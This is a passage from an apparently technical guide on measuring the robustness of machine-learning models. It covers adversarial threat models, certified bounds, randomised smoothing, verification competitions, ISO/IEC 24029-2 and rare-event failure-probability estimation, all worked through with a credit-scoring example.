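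Evidence from practice partly supports the objection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about the six most studied types of attack. All six could apply to systems in use, but researchers often gave the attacker information that outsiders seldom have. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to escape detection. Simple blind changes to the traffic are cheaper and need no knowledge of the model. (The paper has a case to make, since it argues against paying for elaborate defences. And an intruder who did use gradients successfully might leave little evidence.)

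The critics conflate two choices that an evaluator can make separately: which perturbations to allow, and how hard to search among them. They are largely right about the first. An ℓ∞ ball around a photograph is mathematically convenient but describes few real attackers, so a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 is almost no evidence of how a content filter will perform against people who crop and blur images.

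For the second choice, by contrast, a gradient search can measure robustness well even if no attacker would ever use one, because it finds weak points that patient trial and error might also find. A fraudster without access to the lender's model weights can still learn, after enough applications, that overstating savings works as well as overstating income. The sensible test for the lender allows only the changes that applicants can make and searches among them with every tool available, including the model's gradients.

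## Proving a limit on how far the output can change

A guarantee is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's decision. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas after a failed attack, a better one might still succeed.

Every input has a smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.5 shows that the smallest one is at most 0.5. A proof that no perturbation of size 0.2 or less changes the decision shows that the smallest one is larger than 0.2, and 0.2 is then a certified radius for that input.

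Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which it has been proved that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. If a model's certified accuracy is 50% and its accuracy under attack is 60%, its true robust accuracy is between the two. For the 10% of inputs in between, both the attack and the proof failed. A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because the proof method may be too crude.

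### Lipschitz bounds

The simplest guarantees use a limit on how steeply the output can change. A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × (the distance between x and y)

for all x and y in the region of interest. Let g be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The decision can change only if the margin falls to 0, so no perturbation smaller than g(x) / L can change it. With several rivals, the guarantee is the smallest of these ratios. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved this for all the usual distances and for networks built from ReLUs, the common building block that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

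L is the size of the largest gradient in the region. For perturbations measured in Euclidean distance, the gradient's size is its Euclidean length. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for ℓ1 perturbations it is the largest of those absolute values.

For the credit scorer, L is 3 in Euclidean distance. The bound for the applicant is 0.3, which is exactly the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, because a linear model's score can fall at its maximum rate all the way to the threshold.

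For a neural network, the Lipschitz bound usually falls short of the true distance. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs:

output = 3·relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x1 + x2) + 0.7

The answer is "yes" if the network's output is above 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the output is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.7 = 0.7.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick bound on L. If each input moves by up to ε, then x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 each move by up to 2ε. The ReLUs never enlarge a change, and the last layer multiplies it by at most 3 + 1 = 4. The product is 8, which gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.7 / 8 = 0.0875.

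The true distance is larger. Near this input both ReLUs are active, so the output is 2x1 − 4x2 + 0.7. It can change by at most 6ε, so the decision flips at ε = 0.7 / 6, or about 0.117. Multiplying the layers' constants understates this distance by a quarter, even with only two layers. The errors compound in deep networks, and Weng and colleagues note that such global constants often give a very loose bound. A local constant, computed over a ball of radius R around the input, gives a tighter bound, but the guarantee can't extend beyond R.

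Developers can also design a network to have a small constant. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, point out that this approach is limited by what the network can express and how much computation it requires.

### CLEVER estimates the bound without proving it

There is generally no formula for the local constant of a deep network. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating it by sampling, and called the resulting score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It works as follows:

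1. Draw batches of random points within distance R of the input and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each point.
2. Keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, and use that limit as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by L. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose the lender rounds every figure to two decimals before scoring. The score is then flat between steps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. CLEVER estimates L as 0 and returns its highest possible score, R, even though the applicant's approval still flips at about 0.3.

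A function with jumps is not Lipschitz, so it is arguably outside CLEVER's scope. Goodfellow addressed this objection by replacing each jump with a short, very steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz, with a huge constant, but random points almost never land on a ramp. This is the gradient masking that makes attacks fail, and CLEVER does not detect it.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know about any rounding step and can compute the gradient as if it were absent. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. The average score against the second most likely class was 0.142 for the undefended network, 0.102 when the network first reduced the colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 when it first compressed the image, so masking no longer inflated the score. The Carlini–Wagner attack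 needed an average perturbation of 0.206 on the undefended network, above the score, as it should be.

This reply covers only the masking that an evaluator knows about. The general objection remains, because random points can miss a steep region in any network. Even when the score is smaller than the attack's perturbation, a better attack could still succeed with a perturbation smaller than the score. CLEVER takes little compute and is a useful check to run alongside an attack, but its score doesn't certify robustness.

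### Interval propagation

A proof has to cover every point in the region, including those that sampling would miss. Interval propagation does this by passing ranges of values through the network. For the two-ReLU network with a budget of 0.1, x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6].

1. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.3, 0.7], and the sum x1 + x2 lies in [1.3, 1.7].
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
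3. Three times the difference lies in [0.9, 2.1]. Subtracting the sum gives [−0.8, 0.8].
4. Adding 0.7 gives [−0.1, 1.5].

The output can't leave this range, but the range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to prove that the answer stays "yes". The answer does stay "yes", because the output is 2x1 − 4x2 + 0.7 throughout the region and its true range is [0.1, 1.3].

The slack appears because the method does not track that both ReLUs receive the same x1. Reaching −0.1 would require x1 to be 0.9 in the difference and 1.1 in the sum at the same time.

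Linear bound propagation, the basis of the best current tools, fixes this by writing bounds for each neuron as linear expressions in the inputs, so that terms in x1 can cancel. In this example it recovers the exact range. It becomes approximate when a ReLU may be either active or inactive within the region. For example, if z can be anything from −1 to 1, relu(z) lies below the line (z + 1) / 2 and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with these two lines loosens the bounds, but a tool can tighten them by searching for the best α.

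### Complete verification

A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. The usual method, branch and bound, splits the problem into parts when the bounds are too loose, then bounds each part separately.

Even plain intervals are enough for the small network once the verifier splits the range of x1. The output is at least 0.2 for x1 in [1.0, 1.1], but the lower bound for x1 in [0.9, 1.0] is exactly 0. The proof needs a positive bound, so the verifier splits that half again. The output is at least 0.05 for x1 in [0.9, 0.95] and at least 0.15 for x1 in [0.95, 1.0]. The lower bounds on all three parts are now positive, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

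Splitting input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead, treating each undecided one first as active and then as inactive. With k undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2^k cases, though good bounds settle most of them in groups. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

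Research groups compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

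Researchers propose the tasks with the tools' abilities in mind, and the competing teams vote on which sets enter the main track, so the 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of networks. Some tasks are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds without any splitting, solved 1,551 tasks.

The networks are mostly small too. The largest has 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 tasks, and some of those let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that the proposers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

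### Certified accuracy in practice

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition comes from networks that developers had trained to be easy to verify. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more channels per layer. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each picture, with 10,000 test pictures per network. All perturbation budgets are in ℓ∞ distance.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
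|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The unresolved share matters when comparing networks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the standard network's true robust accuracy could be from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's from 60.3% to 74.6%, so the wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

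At a budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.5%, while the best model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of this gap comes from the networks rather than from loose proofs. The verifier left only 1.34% of the pictures unresolved, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. Training for provability produced a network that gets only 57% of unaltered pictures right, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The RobustBench model is probably much more robust, although 75.28% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

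Verification takes a lot of computing even for these modest networks. The 2,994 attempts that ran out of time used about 830 hours of computing in total and produced no result.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the model on many noisy copies and outputs the most common answer. This "smoothed" model comes with a guarantee however large or complicated the original is, because the method doesn't analyse the inside of the network.

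Suppose the original model answers "yes" on a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker then shifts x by a Euclidean distance r. The guarantee follows from how far the share of "yes" answers can fall:

1. We know nothing about the model except p, so we have to assume the worst arrangement of its "yes" region. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is a region with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
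2. Along the direction of the shift, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The region contains a share p of the noisy copies if its boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.
3. A shift of r towards the boundary reduces this distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. As long as that is positive, more than half of the noisy copies still get a "yes".

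The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the full formula for more than two classes as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)), where p_a and p_b are the shares of the two most common answers. Since p_b is at most 1 − p_a, the short formula never gives a larger radius than the full one, though it may give a smaller one.

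For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. But nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use the lower end of a confidence interval. If 0.9 is a lower limit at 99.9% confidence, the radius of 0.64 also holds with 99.9% confidence. If 0.9 is the observed share, say 9,000 out of 10,000 copies, the lower limit at that confidence is about 0.89 and the radius drops to 0.61.

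The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p is about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 1.6.

The credit scorer can be used to test the formula because its exact Euclidean radius is 0.3. With σ = 0.5, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the model approves the applicant with a score of 0.9 on Φ(0.9 / 1.5) = Φ(0.6), or about 73%, of the noisy copies. The formula then gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is exact because a linear model has the flat boundary that the proof assumes as the worst case. A model with a curved boundary may be more robust than its smoothing radius suggests.

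The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender who certifies the smoothed scorer and then uses the original has no guarantee. Using the smoothed scorer means running the model many times for each applicant. The original model also has to work well on noisy inputs. Developers can train it on noisy inputs from the start or, as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes, put a denoising step in front of an existing model. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p but also makes the inputs harder to recognise, which lowers p and reduces accuracy.

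### Where guarantees stop

Most certificates cover only the neighborhood of one input, so a new picture has no certificate until somebody runs the verifier on it. Global guarantees are feasible mainly when the input has few dimensions. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks safety properties of controllers over every state the system can be in, but the states have only two to six dimensions.

A certificate also covers only the perturbations in its specification. Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball, and converting its radius to an ℓ∞ budget means dividing by the square root of the number of input values, so the budget is smaller for larger images. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it guarantees only 0.4/255, less than one step of colour. *An Overview and Prospective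 Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results on the method.

Realistic perturbations are hard to specify in a form that a verifier can use. The competition's safeNLP benchmark concerns filters that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its developers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains them. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but a rewording that the developers didn't generate may lie outside it. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the certified camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

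A subtler problem is that many proofs treat the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, while a computer rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have required the perturbed input to lie exactly within the allowed region. They still tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the output, but a counterexample that relies on this tolerance no longer overturns another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that no rule can settle these cases independently of the software that runs the network. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, include rounding errors in their bounds. With other tools, it is sensible to distrust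 any proof whose margin is close to the size of the rounding error.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT (which came fourth), 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so there may be more errors than they recorded. Two benchmarks test for such errors directly. One hides counterexamples that attacks rarely find, and the other uses logic puzzles with known answers. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the need to trust the verifier.

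### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029-2 standard on formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out a procedure for this kind of proof. The developer writes the requirement and a model of all the system's possible behaviours in mathematical form. A formal method then gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard accepts several methods, including solvers, which give exact results where feasible, and abstract interpretation, which includes interval propagation.

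Its binding rules mostly concern how to state a claim:

- Clearly defined attributes have to determine the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs. For a face detector, one attribute could be a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels.
- Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs has to express this as a stability property.
- A stability criterion has to state the domain, the range of outputs and the property expected. It must hold throughout the domain, and results on a set of examples are not enough.
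- A sensitivity criterion has to state the domain and the thresholds for how far the output may vary.
- Two networks can be compared only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective.

Under the last rule, readers can compare the certified accuracies in the table for the two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, but they cannot compare a network at 2/255 with one at 8/255.

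The standard also covers two properties that robustness tests often leave out. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most, for example whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Experts may disagree about how to rank the inputs, so the standard suggests agreeing on a way to settle this, such as a vote. Reachability concerns what happens over many steps, when the network's outputs affect its later inputs. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, the requirement might be that no sequence of its advisories leads to a collision, given a model of how the aircraft move. This requirement is closer to what passengers care about than the stability of any single advisory, but a proof of it may not hold for real aircraft if the model is inaccurate.

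ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with large networks, and it identifies the self-attention layers of transformers as the hardest part to verify. Its rules for these criteria set no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so a developer could follow them by choosing a domain so small that the proof is trivial.

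## Random perturbations and the probability of failure

Attacks and proofs both concern the worst perturbation within the budget. Typing errors at a lender are a different problem, because nobody chooses them to do harm. The lender needs to know how often such an error changes a decision, and sampling can measure that:

1. State a distribution for the perturbations, for example that every value within the budget is equally likely.
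2. Draw perturbations from it and run the model on each perturbed input.
3. Count the share of draws with an unacceptable output.

That share estimates the failure probability, which for an input x is

P(d(f(x), f(x + δ)) > τ), with δ drawn from the stated distribution

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring a neural network's robustness by its probability of failure under random perturbations. A verifier that finds a counterexample shows only that the network can fail, not how often. Sampling can distinguish a network that fails on one in a billion perturbations from one that fails on half of them. It only requires running the model, so it also works on networks far too large to verify.

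Suppose each input for the loan applicant with a score of 0.9 can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction. An attacker who chooses the errors can always cause a refusal, because the worst errors bring the score to −0.1. If the errors are random and independent, with all values in that range equally likely, they cause a refusal only when they are all close to their worst values. If the errors in a, b and c fall short of their worst values by u, v and w, the score is −0.1 + 2u + v + 2w, so the lender refuses when 2u + v + 2w is at most 0.1. The errors that meet this condition fill a pyramid with a volume of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 / 6, inside a cube of possible errors with a volume of 0.4³, so the probability of refusal is 1 in 1,536.

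### How many draws a test needs

An evaluator who makes 1,000 draws for this applicant has a 52% chance of seeing no failure at all. A test without failures is therefore weak evidence unless it is reported with a bound on the failure probability. The usual bound is the rule of three. If n independent draws produce no failure, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model with failure probability p passes all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches 3. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

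After 1,000 clean draws, the bound is 0.3%, more than four times the true value. It should not be read as an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest a frequency higher than the real one. An evaluator needs 3 million clean draws to lower the bound to one in a million.

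Estimating the failure probability p takes even more draws. With n draws, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p draws. That is 154,000 draws for the applicant and 10 million for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

These figures are for a single input. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) points out that an average over many inputs is easier to estimate, because the least robust inputs dominate it. An applicant with a score of 0.02 loses the loan on almost half of the draws and adds as much to the average as 700 applicants with a score of 0.9. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robustness to random noise, therefore also reports the share of pictures that keep the right label on at least 99% of their draws. For pictures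 that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels correctly without noise, the network keeps the right label on 97.6% of draws when noise of up to 0.03 is added to colour values between 0 and 1, but only 89.8% of the pictures reach the 99% threshold.

### θ-robustness

When a model predicts a number, there may be no obvious line between an acceptable and an unacceptable output. Levene and Harris instead measure how large the error gets. Their θ is the smallest value that satisfies

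P(mean squared error on the noisy test set ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The method is to add fresh noise to every input in the test set, compute the mean squared error against the correct answers, repeat this many times, and take the value that only a share α of the results exceed. With α = 0.05, θ is the 95th percentile. A smaller θ means a more robust network.

θ limits the average error over the test set, not the error of any one prediction, so that 95% is easy to misread. Suppose the credit scorer's ordinary scores are exactly right and σ is 0.1 on every input. For a test set of one applicant, θ is 0.35. For 1,000 applicants, with the same scorer and noise, θ drops to 0.097 because the large and small errors average out. About 300 of those applicants have a squared error above 0.097.

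Levene and Harris tested small networks on five datasets, raising σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where 1 means noise as large as a feature's own standard deviation. For the three classifiers they replaced the squared error with the Brier score, its counterpart for predicted probabilities. They then divided θ by the error without noise, plotted the result against σ and fitted a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped:

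f(σ) = L + (H − L) × exp(−exp(−g(σ − m)))

L and H are the curve's lower and upper limits, g is its growth rate and m is the noise level at which it rises fastest. The fits are close, with R² above 0.99 for every dataset. The table gives the results with noise on all numeric features.

| Dataset | σ at which θ is twice the error without noise | Fitted upper limit (multiple of the error without noise) | Robustness index |
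|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 242 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 93 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | not reached by σ = 1 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.153 | 31 | 0.17 |

The index in the last column is the average share of the noise range over which a dataset's curve lies below the others. Levene and Harris first rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, so the index compares only the curves' shapes. As a result, the cancer-deaths model strangely ranks first, although its error doubles with the smallest amount of noise and approaches 242 times its starting value.

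The doubling point is more useful, but it flatters models that were poor to begin with. The heart disease model has a Brier score of 0.106 without noise, and answering "50%" for every patient would score 0.25, so it doesn't have far to fall. The noise also leaves its 19 categorical features alone. At σ = 1, the fitted curve puts the breast cancer model's θ at about 0.105, which is where the heart disease model starts. (The top two rows are only a proof of concept, with 31 data points each and the same data for training and testing.)

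### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Plain sampling wastes nearly every draw when failures are rare. Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, replaces the rare event with a chain of more common ones. Any error that takes the applicant's score down to 0 also takes it past 0.3 and 0.1, and each stage is fairly common once the one before it has happened:

- The score is at or below 0.3 on 1 draw in 24.
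- Of those draws, 1 in 8 has a score at or below 0.1.
- Of those, 1 in 8 has a score at or below 0.

Multiplying the probabilities from the three stages gives a failure probability of 1/1,536. With 1,000 independent draws at each stage, the relative error of this estimate is about 19%. If the evaluator uses the same 3,000 draws for plain sampling, about two of them will be failures and the relative error will be 72%.

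The hard part is obtaining draws that have already passed a stage. The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues brought to neural networks works like this:

1. Draw N perturbations and score how close each one comes to causing a failure.
2. Set the next level so that the closest 10% reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps that follow the noise distribution, refusing any step that falls back below the level.
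5. Repeat until the level reaches actual failure, then multiply the shares that passed.

If the model can't fail, the levels would keep rising forever, so the procedure stops and returns zero when the product drops below a chosen minimum.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties specified for the network, 172 were known to be violable. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting found a violation of every one, typically in 3 seconds compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. How much faster splitting is depends on how rare the failure is. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per point, each level takes 10 million runs of the network, as many as plain sampling needs in total to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. Using smaller values for these settings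 gave similar estimates on this network, but the required number of steps grew with the number of inputs.

In another experiment the minimum was e^(−250), or about 10^−109. A probability that small is meaningful only under the assumed noise, not as a real-world failure rate, because the assumption is far more likely than that to be wrong.

Tit and colleagues use the model's gradient to steer the moves, which speeds them up. On a linear model with a known answer, this helped only a little at a failure probability of 10^−6 but clearly at 10^−12. They also note that rare-event estimates are usually too low, because many modest underestimates balance a few large overestimates. An underestimate makes the model look safer than it is, so repeating the whole procedure several times is a sensible precaution. If a pass or fail result is enough, the evaluator can test whether the probability is below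 a critical level, as Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) proposed in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*.

Splitting also needs a score for how close an input is to causing a failure. A classifier's margin can serve as this score, but no such number exists for whether a chatbot's answer breaks a safety policy, for example. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from labelled examples by measuring how near an input's internal representation lies to those of known failures. On handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional splitting. They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, even if the evaluator stops early. This bound protects against false alarms, but a safety case needs protection against estimates that are too low. The learned score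 may also miss kinds of failure that are absent from the labelled examples.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also save draws by sampling where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. For the applicant, the evaluator can draw every error from the worst quarter of its range, so that a and c fall by 0.1 to 0.2 and b rises by 0.1 to 0.2. One in 24 of these draws fails. Under the original noise, all three errors land in their worst quarters only 1 time in 64, so each failure counts as 1/64 of a failure, and the estimated probability of failure is again 1/24 × 1/64 = 1/1,536.

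This works because no error outside that corner can flip the decision. A neural network may fail in several separate regions, and a sampler aimed at only one of them underestimates the probability of failure. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) addresses this problem, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a growing use of normalizing flows, neural networks that learn where to sample. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use an adversarial attack to find where to sample. Their estimates were accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

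*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that importance sampling on text has to find an input that triggers the rare output, and will probably return zero if it doesn't. The alternative is to fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and compute the probability from that. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to such a distribution, for outputs with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 in models of one to four layers. Their method was often the most accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method sometimes scored better because it tends to overestimate. Any error in the fitted distribution affects the estimates from both methods.

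### How much depends on the chosen noise

Every failure probability so far assumes a noise distribution, and evaluators often pick uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. The applicant's 1 in 1,536 is quite sensitive to that choice:

| Errors in the three inputs | Approval flips |
|---|---|
| Uniform up to 0.2, independent | 1 in 1,536 |
| Gaussian with the same standard deviation, independent | about 1 in 210 |
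| Uniform up to 0.2, but income and savings share the same error | 1 in 128 |
| Always exactly 0.2 up or down, independent | 1 in 8 |

The third row has the same errors in each input as the first, but one cause, such as a wrong exchange rate, now affects two inputs together. An evaluator who checks the size of each error separately would not notice the difference.

The same happens with images. At a noise radius of 0.12, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise, but only 31% under Gaussian noise and 30% under Laplace noise.

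Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, search for the least favourable distribution of perturbations within a permitted family. They prove that the resulting score can't be higher than the score under any fixed distribution in the family, or lower than worst-case robustness. For one CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 16/255, 97% of correct answers remained correct under uniform noise, 95% under Gaussian noise, 76% under the learned distribution and 0% under AutoAttack.

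The learned score is a useful warning when nobody knows the real noise, but it depends on which family of distributions is searched. If the family includes distributions that always produce the same chosen perturbation for a given input, the score equals worst-case robustness. This network scored between 65% and 85% depending on the settings. In theory, noise that can adapt to each picture is at least as harmful as noise that cannot, yet the network scored 84% with adaptive noise and 73% with non-adaptive noise. The search must have missed worse distributions, so the measured score may be too high, as it may be after a weak attack.

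### Accidents and attackers

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst perturbation is overly conservative, and that developers should aim for robustness to most perturbations instead of all. The table uses *PRBench* results to compare these two goals. It gives the share of all CIFAR-10 test pictures that a network classifies correctly. The noise columns are ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive uniform noise.

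| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| On uniform random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. This conclusion depends on their score, which leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong without noise. When all pictures are counted, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about ten points under mild noise and improves it only when the noise is strong. A developer who expects faint sensor noise and no attackers would do better to train on noise.

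The same noise-trained network has no protection against an attacker, and no amount of random testing would reveal this. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has, and weights of equal size. Suppose an attacker can flip its decision by changing every input by half of the budget ε. If independent uniform noise of up to ε is added to every input instead, Hoeffding's inequality puts the failure probability below e^(−384), or about 10^−167. Even the best rare-event estimator would correctly estimate a negligible risk, yet the attacker would succeed every time. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not be suitable when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest counterexample can then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

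The failure probability also describes the threat from some attackers, provided the lender multiplies it by the number of attempts. A fraudster who knows nothing about the scorer and resubmits the application with new random errors needs about 1,500 attempts on average to succeed. The calculation is no longer valid once the fraudster learns from the answers and starts to search for errors that work.

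For accidental errors, the probability of failure is a better measure than the worst case, which would class the applicant's approval as not robust because of a combination of errors that almost never occurs. But the probability is only as reliable as the evidence for the noise distribution. A lender can get that evidence by comparing a sample of applications with the original documents, which shows how large the errors are and whether they occur together. Without such records, it makes sense to report the failure probability under several plausible distributions and rely on the highest.

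## Extreme events and inputs outside the training range

A typing error changes a figure or two on one loan application, while a recession changes most of the figures on most applications, by larger amounts and in the same direction. Suppose a recession lowers our applicant's income by 1 and savings by 0.5, and raises debt by 0.5. The score drops from 0.9 to −2.6. Independent errors of up to 0.2 can never take it below −0.1, so testing the model with such errors would not show how it behaves in a recession, however many we sampled.

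When an input becomes extreme, the correct output usually changes too, so the evaluator has to compare the model's output with what actually happened, such as whether a borrower repaid or how hot a day became. Rare events provide few such outcomes, and most methods for testing extremes try to make up for that shortage.

### What models do beyond their training range

Suppose the lender uses the unemployment rate to predict the share of loans that will default, and its training data come from years when unemployment was between 4% and 8%. A decision tree divides this range into intervals and predicts the average default rate in each. If the average in the top interval is 4.8%, the tree also predicts 4.8% for every higher unemployment rate. A linear model's prediction, say default rate = 1 + 0.5 × unemployment, keeps rising with unemployment, to 7% when unemployment is 12% and 11% when it is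 20%.

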